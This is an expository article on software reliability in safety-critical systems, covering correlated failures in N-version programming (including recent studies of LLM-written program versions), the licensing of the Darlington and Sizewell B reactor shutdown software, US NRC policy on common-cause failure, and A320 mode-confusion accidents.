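A majority vote among three such programs fails on a difficult input with probability $3(0.1)^2 - 2(0.1)^3 = 0.028$, or 0.00028 over all inputs. Voting reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 3.6. If the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 300. On any input where $\theta$ is greater than one half, the majority is wrong more often than a single program.

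Bishop describes one way in which this pattern arises. Programs often combine several conditions with a logical OR, which gives "true" if any of them is true. A mistake that makes one condition wrong cannot affect the result unless all the others are false. Suppose they are all false for a fraction $P_0$ of inputs, and two programs make unrelated internal mistakes with probabilities $a$ and $b$. Their visible failure rates are $aP_0$ and $bP_0$, but they fail together with probability $abP_0$. The ratio of this to the rate under independence is

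$$\frac{abP_0}{aP_0 \times bP_0} = \frac{1}{P_0}.$$

If $P_0$ is 1%, the programs fail together a hundred times as often as independence predicts, as in the example above. Bishop points out that the launch interceptor problem contains many ORs and may be something of a worst case for this effect. The failures of other programs might therefore overlap less than those of Knight and Leveson's programs. But there was little opportunity for such masking in the NASA programs, and common faults still limited the benefit of voting.

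### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that every team finds the same inputs difficult. If the teams use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

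Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose, as before, each method has difficulty with 1% of inputs. If the two sets of difficult inputs overlap only by chance, the programs fail together once in a million runs, as they would if their failures were independent. If the sets do not overlap, the programs never fail together.

Researchers have found both positive and negative correlations between real faults. Bishop and colleagues took reactor protection programs written by teams in England, Norway and Finland, switched individual faults on and off, and measured how often pairs of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so much more often than they would have if the failures were independent, and others much less often. In the strongest negative correlations, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so the two faults could not make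 both programs wrong at once.

It is difficult to know in advance which kind of correlation a new pair of programs will have. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) point out in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that, according to the aviation guidelines DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, engineers cannot usually measure how dissimilar programs are. Makers therefore usually use dissimilar software as protection beyond the normal development work. Dissimilar software also cannot correct a wrong requirement, such as the A320's rule for recognising a landing.

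### Airbus, Boeing and flight CI202

Airbus kept dissimilar software in the A320 as an extra precaution, while Boeing relied more on dissimilar hardware for the 777. According to Ashmore and colleagues, who draw on accounts by Yeh, the 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three computing lanes. The lanes use processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD, which require different compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions). Separate teams developed the software, but they all used the language Ada, and most of the dissimilarity comes from the processors and compilers.

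Boeing had learned from an earlier project, the 7J7, that it was hard to keep separate teams independent. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that the answers undermined their separation. Teams in the NASA experiment also asked an average of 150 questions each. Neither Airbus nor Boeing claimed a particular gain in reliability from diverse software, which was sensible given the evidence.

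Identical computers can fail together after years of good service. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on China Airlines flight CI202, an Airbus A330, failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without any other failure of this kind. By the $3/n$ rule, even a perfect record over that many flights could only have shown that such failures happen less than about once in three million flights.

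Bishop recommends considering diversity at a higher level, with systems that use different functions to protect against the same danger, because this can also guard against a wrong requirement. The American nuclear regulator adopted a diversity rule for reactor protection in the 1990s.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have made extra versions of a program easier to produce, so researchers have begun to repeat the old experiments. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agent systems, which use language models to write and test software. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed 200 acceptance tests.

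On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

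Ron and colleagues still consider the technique useful, because majority voting reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million. That improvement depends heavily on one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures per million. Voting can protect against one unusually poor program, but it cannot help when two of the three programs make the same mistake.

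In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the rest. Of the single programs, 88% solved their problem completely, compared with 91% of groups of five programs that used majority voting. This improvement was 44% of what independent failures would have given, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made little difference. The best pair of models reached 97%, slightly below the 98% that the best model reached alone.

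Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, and contest problems are much simpler than flight control software. They argue that contest problems should favour independence because they are self-contained and clearly specified. If so, programs for larger systems would be no more independent, but nobody has yet tested this on safety-critical software.

It is also unclear whether better models will make more independent mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers models' answers in general rather than programs, reports more correlation among accurate models. That paper measures how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues count failures on the same test. The 2025 paper also reports more correlation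 between models from the same developer, so programs written by models from several developers will probably share fewer failures than programs all written by one model.

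## Licensing the first computerised reactor shutdown systems: Darlington and Sizewell B

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Its reliability is easier to test than a flight control system's, but the first attempts to license software for this job in Canada and Britain were long and expensive.

Sensors in three or four channels measure quantities such as coolant temperature and neutron flow. When a reading passes its threshold, that channel votes for a shutdown, or trip. If enough channels vote for one, the system drops control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction, then starts pumps and operates valves to limit the consequences. Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, explains that the functions are mostly simple but numerous, so wired equipment fills many cabinets. Computers take up less room and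 can calculate quantities such as the heat output of the fuel, for which wired circuits use rough approximations and large safety margins. France adopted computers early, and by the mid-1990s its computerised protection systems had run for about 100 plant-years.

An inspector could approve a wired system by tracing its circuits on a diagram, testing each function and calculating how often the parts would fail. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised the British nuclear authorities, argues that this method does not work for software because software's logic is discontinuous. A relay that works at 299 and 301 degrees will almost certainly work at 300, but a program may treat 300 as a special case and get it wrong. Successful tests therefore reveal less about other inputs, and the effect of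 a small change is harder to predict.

### Darlington: inspecting the code after it was written

In 1982, the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro decided that computers would make all the shutdown decisions at Darlington, its new station near Toronto. There were two systems, each with its own computers and method of shutting down the reactor. Their software consisted of 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal. Bishop points out that because the shutdown mechanisms are separate, no vote between the two systems is needed.

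By 1987, the Canadian regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, doubted that Ontario Hydro had engineered the software properly. The programmers had written and extensively tested the code, but many design documents did not exist. According to *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, one of the engineers who later verified the software, the underlying problem was that nobody had an agreed measure of acceptable engineering for such software or could quantify its reliability. An international standard for reactor software, IEC 880, had appeared in 1986, but Welbourne recalls that the regulator decided to apply it only when the work was well advanced. Ontario Hydro had already tried a verification method based on the work of Nancy Leveson, co-author of the 27-program experiment, but it did not satisfy the regulator.

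The regulator hired the computer scientist David Parnas to advise it. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe his procedure for each of the two systems:

1. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a mathematically precise description, in tables, of what the system should do.
2. A team of analysts read the code and wrote a program function table for every subprogram. The table gave the outputs directly in terms of the inputs, leaving out the intermediate variables.
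3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated each mathematical difference to see whether it would change the system's behaviour.
4. The utility and the manufacturer presented the results to the regulator at a meeting led by an independent consultant.

This made-up example shows what the comparison can detect. A subprogram should request a trip at 300 degrees and cancel the request at 295, so that the request does not switch on and off when the temperature hovers near the limit.

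| Temperature | Required output | Output of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Above 300 | Trip | Trip |
| Exactly 300 | Trip | Same as before |
| Between 295 and 300 | Same as before | Same as before |
| 295 or below | No trip | No trip |

The programmer has written "greater than 300" instead of "300 or more". A tester might never try exactly 300, but the tables have to cover every possible input. The analysts would then decide whether the difference matters.

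They did almost all of this by hand. Kelly's example, a routine with only 34 executable lines, would need about 21 pages of tables. The complete set filled 24 two-inch binders. He and many of his colleagues worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year.

Kelly estimates the cost of the verification at 18 million dollars in one place and at more than 30 million in another. Delaying the station could easily cost more. At 8% interest on 8 billion dollars, his lower figure for the station's cost, Ontario Hydro would pay about 1.8 million dollars a day, so ten days of delay would cost about as much as his lower estimate for the verification. Ontario Hydro agreed to the procedure "reluctantly", when the station was finished but not yet licensed.

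In 1990, the regulator licensed Darlington provisionally for a limited number of years. It was satisfied that the systems would work safely, but it allowed no changes to them, because it could not easily judge a change without repeating the whole inspection. It also told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software to make it easier to maintain.

Kelly thinks the money brought no increase in safety. He argues that the procedure checked the code against its requirements in extreme detail but ignored the compiler, the timing and the kernel (the core of the operating software). Wassyng and colleagues also consider the exercise extremely costly, but mainly blame the decision to verify the software after it was finished. Kelly's criticism of the gaps is fair. But even if the inspection made the code no safer, it gave the regulator a reason to believe the code was safe, which extensive testing had not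 done. Kelly accepts that developers must demonstrate correctness as well as achieve it.

### The Canadian standards

Ontario Hydro and the manufacturer then wrote a standard for safety-critical software, with detailed procedures for each stage of the work. Engineers now wrote both the requirements and the design as tables. They could check the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, instead of comparing the code with the requirements in one large step. Lawford and Wassyng describe how a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified most of the functional requirements in the redesigned systems.

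The designers also listed the likely future changes and confined each to a single module. Where a constant might change, they verified the software for a range of values, so that a later adjustment within the range would not need a new proof.

The procedures explained the reason for each step, which the committees that write software standards seldom do. Critics objected at the time that a standard should only state what to do. The regulator followed the work from the beginning and did not have to inspect every line at the end. It closely examined one slice of the finished product, and the developers could not know in advance which one it would choose. Engineers later applied the standards to a Canadian-designed reactor in South Korea.

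### Sizewell B: a smaller claim for a larger program

British regulators learned from Darlington while assessing Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor that Nuclear Electric was building in Suffolk. The reactor's primary protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code, five times as many as the two Darlington systems combined. A minister told Parliament that the computers would protect against all faults, and that a secondary system without computers would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard 1989).

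The target probability of failure on demand was 1 in 1,000 for the software and 1 in 10,000 for the wired system, according to Salako and Zhao (2022) in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

Welbourne's round numbers help to explain why two systems were necessary. Regulators typically want all releases of radioactivity together to happen less than about once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year. The probability that protection fails when one of them occurs must therefore be below

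$$\frac{10^{-6} \text{ per year}}{10 \text{ per year}} = 10^{-7}.$$

Welbourne says that engineers cannot justify a figure better than about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ for any single system, even a wired one, because human errors can affect all its redundant parts. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, likewise found that common-cause failures, and not random ones, limited the claims for both Sizewell systems. But if the two systems fail independently, the chance that both fail is

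$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}.$$

The wired system thus raised the failure probability that the software could be allowed from one in ten million to one in a thousand, at least for the common faults. If only the computers cover a fault, and the software fails one time in a thousand, the fault must happen less than about once in a thousand years to keep releases below one in a million years.

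It is easier to believe that two shutdown systems fail independently when one of them contains no software. As Welbourne understood it, the claim at Darlington was a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 for each computerised system, with the two treated as independent. Littlewood and colleagues warn that extremely high reliability claims based on complete independence between software systems "are not believable". Even if the two systems use different technology, an earthquake, a fire or a mistaken requirement could disable both.

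### Too little scrutiny or too much?

The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that the government's advisers on nuclear safety were concerned that the wired back-up system did not cover all possible faults. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the British regulator, had also asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending it as a "prudent" measure. The company denied the back-up was inadequate. It said it would meet its legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, which means taking further measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

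In January 1993, the British Computer Society sent the inspectorate an open letter with seven recommendations. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that the society considered it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. The society also found gaps in the evidence that the program matched its specification, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager replied that the safety case did not depend on perfect software.

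His reply is consistent with the target of 1 in 1,000, which allows for some failures. It is less convincing for the rare faults that the wired system did not cover, and the critics were right to press for more protection against those. Neither the inspectorate nor Nuclear Electric changed its approach. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate thought it was already addressing the society's concerns, and Nuclear Electric saw no need to change the primary system.

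Staff at Sizewell felt the public criticism was unfair. One complained in Virus Bulletin's *Sizewell B* (1993) that critics had taken things out of context and that the system "has not had a fair hearing". Official scrutiny was heavy. Welbourne cites a figure of 250 person-years for demonstrating the software's integrity, or one person-year for every 400 lines of code, and advises caution about using computers for protection because the cost of getting them approved is so uncertain.

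### Reading the code and checking the chips

*Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes the "special case procedure" that the inspectorate had developed for software-based protection. The inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, independent assessment of the design, and testing from the prototype onwards. Nuclear Electric could not load fuel until the inspectorate had approved the safety case.

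Much of the independent work was static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Ward (1993) reports on this work in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*. The analysts used MALPAS, a set of tools that can compare a program mathematically with its specification. As at Darlington, they analysed software that others had already written.

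Static analysis can find faults too rare for testing to reveal. *Looking for needles in haystacks* (Stroud, 2026) describes one such bug, which causes a failure about once in 100 years of continuous operation.

Analysts read source code, but the processor runs machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. A compiler error could introduce a fault that was not in the code the analysts had approved. Nuclear Electric therefore had to show that the contents of the memory chips were equivalent to the source code. This addressed one of the gaps Kelly had criticised at Darlington.

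The company also connected the system to a test harness, which fed it randomly generated sequences of plant readings and monitored its responses. These dynamic tests checked the hardware and software together.

In 1990, the government expected Nuclear Electric to load fuel at Sizewell B in December 1993. The inspectorate was still assessing the software in October 1993. The plant began generating electricity in February 1995, according to ONR (2025), the present British nuclear regulator.

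### How many tests would be enough?

By the $3/n$ rule, a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, a system just at that limit must have at most a 1% chance of passing all $n$ tests:

$$(1-0.0001)^n \leq 0.01, \quad\text{so}\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 46{,}000.$$

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
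|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 46,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 46 million |

According to Welbourne, engineers at Darlington demonstrated about 10,000 successful trips in random tests. On their own, that many tests without a failure give 99% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 1 in 2,200. They give about 63% confidence in the claimed 1 in 10,000, so the claim had to rest partly on the inspection and other evidence. The Sizewell software's target was 1 in 1,000, which fewer than half as many tests could have supported with 99% confidence. Welbourne gives no number for the Sizewell tests. At Dungeness B, another British station, engineers later ran 395 tests on a computer system without a failure, enough for about 98% confidence in a claim of 1 in 100.

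These numbers require realistic tests and testers who recognise every failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that if the system fails, engineers normally repair it and begin a new sequence of tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that, under some cautious starting assumptions, no number of successes after a single failure can restore the required confidence.

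The calculation also assumes that the result of one test does not affect the chances of the next. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successes tend to come in clusters, perhaps because the tests are too easy. On the most pessimistic reading of this doubt, clean tests increase the assessor's confidence at first but eventually reduce it, because a very long run without failures starts to suggest that something is wrong with the tests. The 2022 paper on correlated tests finds that this reversal disappears if the assessor also has good reason to believe that the software may contain no faults. Static analysis can provide such a reason, so it makes the test results more useful as well as finding faults directly.

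The British study group concluded in 1998 that engineers can demonstrate only "quite modest" levels of software reliability, and that safety cases should not require more. British practice still combines the two kinds of evidence. According to Kuball (2024), EDF, which now operates Sizewell B, first assesses how well the manufacturer developed a system. EDF's own staff or agents then carry out separate checks, which can include static analysis and random testing.

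## United States policy on software failure in reactor protection, 1993 to 2026

Canadian and British regulators spent years looking for reasons to trust particular shutdown programs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, also reviews how developers write such software, but since 1993 it has required applicants to plan for its failure. They must assume that one fault disables every redundant channel at once, and show that the plant would remain safe.

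Redundant analogue channels can also fail together. According to the NRC's *NUREG/CR-6303*, which sets out a method for analysing protection systems, engineers could usually attribute such failures to slow processes such as corrosion or wear, which maintenance staff have a chance to notice. A software fault gives no such warning. By the 1990s, some American plants already used computers for part of their reactor protection. The first was Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, where computers handled two of the conditions for tripping the reactor, according to the NRC's *Item A-19*.

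### The four points of the 1993 policy

In April 1993, the NRC's staff proposed a policy in a paper numbered SECY-93-087. The commissioners who head the agency approved a modified version that July, in a memorandum known as SRM-SECY-93-087. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* gives its four points:

1. The applicant assesses whether the design has enough diversity and defence in depth (successive layers of protection) to cope with common-cause failures.
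2. The applicant analyses each such failure together with each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and shows that the design has enough diversity for every one.
3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of doing the same job or a different one. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable that too.
4. The control room must have displays and manual controls for the critical safety functions, independent of the safety computers and different from them.

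The commissioners had softened the staff's version. They regarded these failures as less likely than the events a plant must be designed to withstand, so they let applicants use best-estimate calculations, which assume realistic conditions instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. They also dropped a requirement that the manual controls be "safety grade", the strictest class of equipment, and left the need for separate wiring to case-by-case judgement.

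In this simplified example with made-up times, the pumps that feed water to a reactor's steam generators stop. The steam generators carry away the reactor's heat, so the protection system should shut the reactor down and start back-up pumps. The protection system's four channels all run the same program.

The applicant first identifies the shared program as a weakness. It then assumes that none of the four channels acts, and calculates what would happen from normal operating conditions. The failure has disabled a safety function, so the plant needs another way to perform it. A simple circuit without software could detect the low water level, drop the control rods and start the pumps. The operators could also do this by hand if they had enough time and information. If they need ten minutes and the core would start to suffer damage after 20, manual action is enough, but if damage would start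 after two minutes, the plant would need the automatic circuit. The operators cannot rely on screens that the failed computers control, so the fourth point calls for separate displays and switches.

The applicant repeats the exercise for every accident in the safety analysis. This is more demanding than the approach at Sizewell B, where the wired system did not cover the rarest faults. In return, an American applicant did not have to claim a specific failure probability for the software.

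### The 1997 review

The NRC held a workshop with the industry in September 1993 but reached no consensus on how to regulate digital systems, so it asked the National Research Council for advice. The Council's report, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), endorsed the policy and the assumption that software could fail in every channel. It cited a fault that the Turkey Point plant in Florida had reported in 1994. During certain automatic self-tests, which were meant to make the equipment more dependable, the software could ignore a real emergency signal that arrived 15 seconds or more after the test began.

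The committee disagreed with the NRC about what counts as diverse. Guidelines from 1996 accepted two digital systems with the same function as long as they came from different vendors. The committee objected because experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. It also described a case from 1990, when a mathematician found that a widely used program, MACSYMA, gave the wrong sign for

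$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{x + \frac{1}{x} - 2}\;dx = \frac{4}{3}.$$

Other people tried the same problem on four more packages, three of which also gave $-4/3$. Different developers had written the packages, in different languages and in some cases in different countries. The expression under the root equals $(x-1)^2/x$, and it is easy to mistake its root for $(x-1)/\sqrt{x}$, which is negative between 0 and 1.

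Inspecting two programs for diversity would not solve the problem either. An inspector would have to show that the programs have different errors. That would require finding the errors, which the developers could then remove. The committee therefore preferred systems that perform different functions, such as one that trips the reactor on low water level and another that trips it on high pressure.

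The National Research Council's sharpest criticism was of the licensing process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no generally applicable requirements for digital upgrades and reviewed each one separately. The council accepted that this might have been necessary at first, but thought the NRC now had enough experience to write general rules. Uncertainty about what reviewers would ask for, and its cost, had become a major reason utilities were reluctant to upgrade. A draft NRC letter of 1992 would have made matters worse by treating every safety-related digital upgrade as raising an unreviewed safety question. The council's committee said this went against the existing rule, which lets operators make many changes without the NRC's prior approval.

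The committee also thought engineers could use random testing and expert judgement to estimate an upper limit on the probability of software failure, and include that limit in a plant's risk calculations. One member, Nancy Leveson, a co-author of the 27-program experiment, dissented from that conclusion.

### Attempts to make reviews more predictable

The NRC published its first review guidance specifically for digital systems in 1997. The guidance relied more than earlier reviews on evidence of a disciplined development process (Benner and Arndt, *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*, 2021).

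Despite the general guidance, industry representatives told the commissioners in November 2006 that they were worried about utilities' ability to license digital safety systems. A project from 2008 to 2011 produced interim guidance on seven subjects, including common-cause failure. The NRC tried out one part of this guidance, a new licensing procedure, on a protection system for the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Operators still hesitated, and the NRC staff drew up another plan in 2016.

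In 2018, the NRC clarified how operators could upgrade less important systems without prior approval, if they documented why a common-cause failure was unlikely or tolerable. That year it also offered a procedure for major upgrades that required one submission instead of two and gave operators a decision earlier in the design work. Operators can then avoid building a system that the NRC might reject, but the agency may have to repeat its review if the design later changes significantly.

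### The dispute over ageing analogue equipment

*Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Thomas and Scarola, 2018), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, says that some operators had put off upgrades because common-cause failure was so difficult to address. These operators were paying heavily to maintain analogue equipment while suppliers left the market and spare parts ran short.

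Thomas and Scarola proposed investigating two other defences. One was to ensure that no single event could trigger a hidden fault in several functions at once. The other was to test a device with every combination of inputs and internal states, which works only for simple devices. A device with 14 on/off inputs and memory cells in total has $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ combinations, but a device with 100 has about $10^{30}$.

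The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, argued that the policy was out of date. Campbell (2022), in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, attributed it to three worries of the early 1990s: little nuclear experience with digital equipment, no standards for its design, and little guidance on developing software. He said that other industries had since dealt with all three, and that the required back-ups added cost and complexity, which delayed equipment that could make plants safer. He cited a utility that had installed digital controls for feedwater and turbines, after which reactor trips associated with those systems fell by 74% to 95%.

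That record is impressive, but it comes from control systems, which run all the time and so reveal many of their faults quickly. A protection system is needed only in rare events, and a fall in unnecessary trips does not show whether it would respond to one. Campbell's stronger points were that a diverse back-up does not help if it shares a mistaken requirement with the main system, and that mistaken requirements had contributed to more of the nuclear plant events that researchers studied than any other factor. He also cited trials in which engineers using newer methods of hazard analysis found known defects in designs without being told about them. He wanted applicants to be able to use such methods alongside diversity, and to decide where diversity was worthwhile.

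The NRC staff agreed to allow more methods but would not accept a confident estimate of how rarely the software fails. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* said there was still too little experience to quantify the probability of a digital common-cause failure with confidence. Nobody can ensure that a design is completely free of such failures, so an applicant who wants less diversity has to give other reasons for confidence in the design.

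In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also supported giving applicants more choice. The committee, which advises the commissioners independently of the staff, was mainly concerned about the manual controls. A processor can lock up silently, or a program can run out of time before processing every safety function. The committee therefore wanted operators to be able to shut down the reactor without relying on software, and asked the commissioners to confirm that the parts of the 1993 policy not under revision still applied.

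The staff's doubts about the numbers are reasonable, because even a modest claim requires many realistic tests. But those doubts do not mean that every accident, however rare, needs its own diverse back-up. It is also unclear how much of the delay the diversity requirement caused. The 1997 committee blamed unpredictable reviews, and operators were still complaining about them two decades later.

### What changed in 2023

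In August 2022, the staff asked the commissioners in SECY-22-0076 to let applicants take risk into account. The commissioners approved the proposal with some edits on 25 May 2023. Veil (2023) issued the revised text to the staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

| Subject | 1993 policy | 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the assessment | No allowance for differences in risk | In proportion to the system's importance to risk |
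| Method | Best-estimate analysis of every accident | Best-estimate analysis, a risk-informed approach, or both |
| If software failure could disable a safety function | A diverse means | A diverse means, other measures with adequate justification, or a demonstration that the failure is not significant to risk |
| Manual controls and displays | Independent and diverse | The same, unless another approach gives a comparable level of safety |

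A diverse means is still required if the failure is significant to risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate. The NRC gives reviewers detailed guidance in *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, whose ninth revision appeared in May 2024. The guidance still states that testers cannot fully test most digital systems or know every way they might fail.

The risk-informed approach can help an applicant even if nobody knows how reliable the software is. The yearly chance of core damage from one type of accident is roughly

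$$f \times p_s \times p_r,$$

where $f$ is how often the accident happens per year, $p_s$ is the chance that the software then fails in every channel, and $p_r$ is the chance that the remaining defences fail as well. To be as cautious as possible, set $p_s = 1$, and suppose that the other defences fail one time in ten. If the feedwater pumps stop once a year, the result is core damage once in ten years, which is plainly unacceptable. If the accident is a pipe break that happens once in 100,000 years, the result is once in a million years. The applicant might then argue that the pipe break needs no diverse back-up, without claiming anything about the software.

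The Nuclear Energy Institute complained that the draft guidance pushed applicants to assume that the software is certain or very likely to fail, and that this assumption could distort the results. The staff disagreed. A cautious failure probability exaggerates the risk, but a low one would require evidence that the staff consider missing.

### The Limerick upgrade

On 2 January 2026, the NRC approved a digital protection system for both reactors at Limerick in Pennsylvania. According to NRC (2026), Limerick is the first operating plant with permission to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. The Oconee plant in South Carolina already had a digital reactor protection system. Combining several functions in one system makes common-cause failure more important, because a single fault may now affect functions that used to have separate equipment.

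The owner, Constellation, had submitted its *Review of Limerick Generating Station Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2022) that August, six weeks before the main application. Constellation therefore prepared the analysis while the 1993 policy was still in force. The policy did not stop Constellation from proposing the project, though it may have made such projects expensive.

The NRC accepted the application for review in December 2022 and took more than three years to approve it. Its approval letter, *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), lists 30 supplementary letters from Constellation. One of them replaced the whole application because the company had accidentally included confidential information in the public parts.

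Constellation (2026) puts the cost of the modernisation at $167 million. The company will install the system in phases and fit the digital control rooms during refuelling outages, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. The NRC gave its approval before all the hardware testing was finished. Before restarting Unit 1 with the new system, Constellation must finish testing and analysing whether critical components can withstand earthquakes, the conditions inside the plant and electromagnetic interference.

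## Flight deck automation and the late arrival of human factors rules

American reactor owners have to plan for software that fails, but airline crews have also crashed when the software was following their instructions, because they believed they had given it different ones. Researchers call this mode confusion. A mode is a setting that determines the automation's goal. An autopilot may have modes for holding an altitude, descending at a chosen rate or following a chosen angle towards the runway, and the same knob can have a different effect in each. An engineer who lists the ways parts can fail will miss this danger, because no part has failed.

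### Mont Sainte-Odile, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 hit a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the crew had prepared for a different approach and changed their plan when they were almost over the airport. The captain then briefed a 3.3-degree descent.

The autopilot panel had one knob and one window for two modes, with a button to switch between them. The pilot set an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode and a rate of descent in vertical speed mode, where the window left off the last two digits. So "-3.3" meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, and "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. A label near the digits showed which mode was active.

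At a ground speed of $V$ knots and a descent angle of $\gamma$, an aircraft loses about $101.3 \times V \times \tan\gamma$ feet per minute. At 140 knots, the two settings compare as follows:

| Mode | Window | Rate of descent | Angle | Height lost in 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | -3.3 | About 800 ft/min | 3.3° | About 600 ft |
| Vertical speed | -33 | 3,300 ft/min | About 13° | About 2,500 ft |

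The aircraft began descending from 5,000 feet and struck the mountain at 2,620 feet about 45 seconds later. On a normal descent, it would still have been at about 4,300 feet, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. The pilots had never flown together, omitted several required callouts and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. About 15 seconds before the impact, the captain remarked that they needed to watch the descent.

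In the *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the French Commission of Investigation thought it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood the mode or set the wrong value, but nobody proved that they had confused the modes. The Commission thought a fault in the panel "very improbable" but did not rule it out. It believed the design of the controls could have contributed either way, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*.

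The certifying authorities had considered this hazard. A European special condition required the A320 to show the crew which mode was active by more than the position of a button. Someone also pointed out during certification that the two displays were similar. The authorities accepted the design because they expected the mode labels and the pilots' main displays to clear up any confusion, and expected the crew to monitor the descent.

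A ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is too close to terrain, would most likely have prevented the accident. The United States began requiring these systems in the mid-1970s, and crashes of this type there fell from an average of 2.8 a year to two or fewer in each of the next four years. Early versions produced many false alarms in French trials, so France recommended the systems but did not require them, and Air Inter had not installed them.

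Within a month of the accident, the French authority warned airlines about confusing the two modes, a step the Commission of Investigation approved. The Commission also recommended showing the chosen value on each pilot's main display and in ordinary units on the panel. Airbus added two zeros to the window, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute now appears as "-3300". The FAA did not order airlines to make the change.

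### Habsheim, Bangalore and Nagoya

The crash at Habsheim in June 1988 is a weaker example of mode confusion. An A320 carrying passengers at an air show flew along the runway at about 30 feet with its engines at idle, then sank into the trees beyond, killing three passengers. The investigators blamed the decision to fly so low and so slowly, and found that the engines had responded normally when the crew applied power. The captain, Michel Asseline, maintained that the computers had limited his commands and prevented the aircraft from climbing. Envelope protection does limit how far a pilot can raise the nose, so he may have been right that the computers limited his commands. But the aircraft was already flying so slowly that raising the nose further would have risked a stall.

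In February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 hit the ground short of the runway at Bangalore, and 92 people died. The automation was in a descent mode that keeps the engines at idle, and the aircraft slowed as the crew tried to stay on the approach path. The Indian inquiry faulted the pilots for reacting too late. It thought one of them had probably turned the altitude knob when he meant to set a vertical speed.

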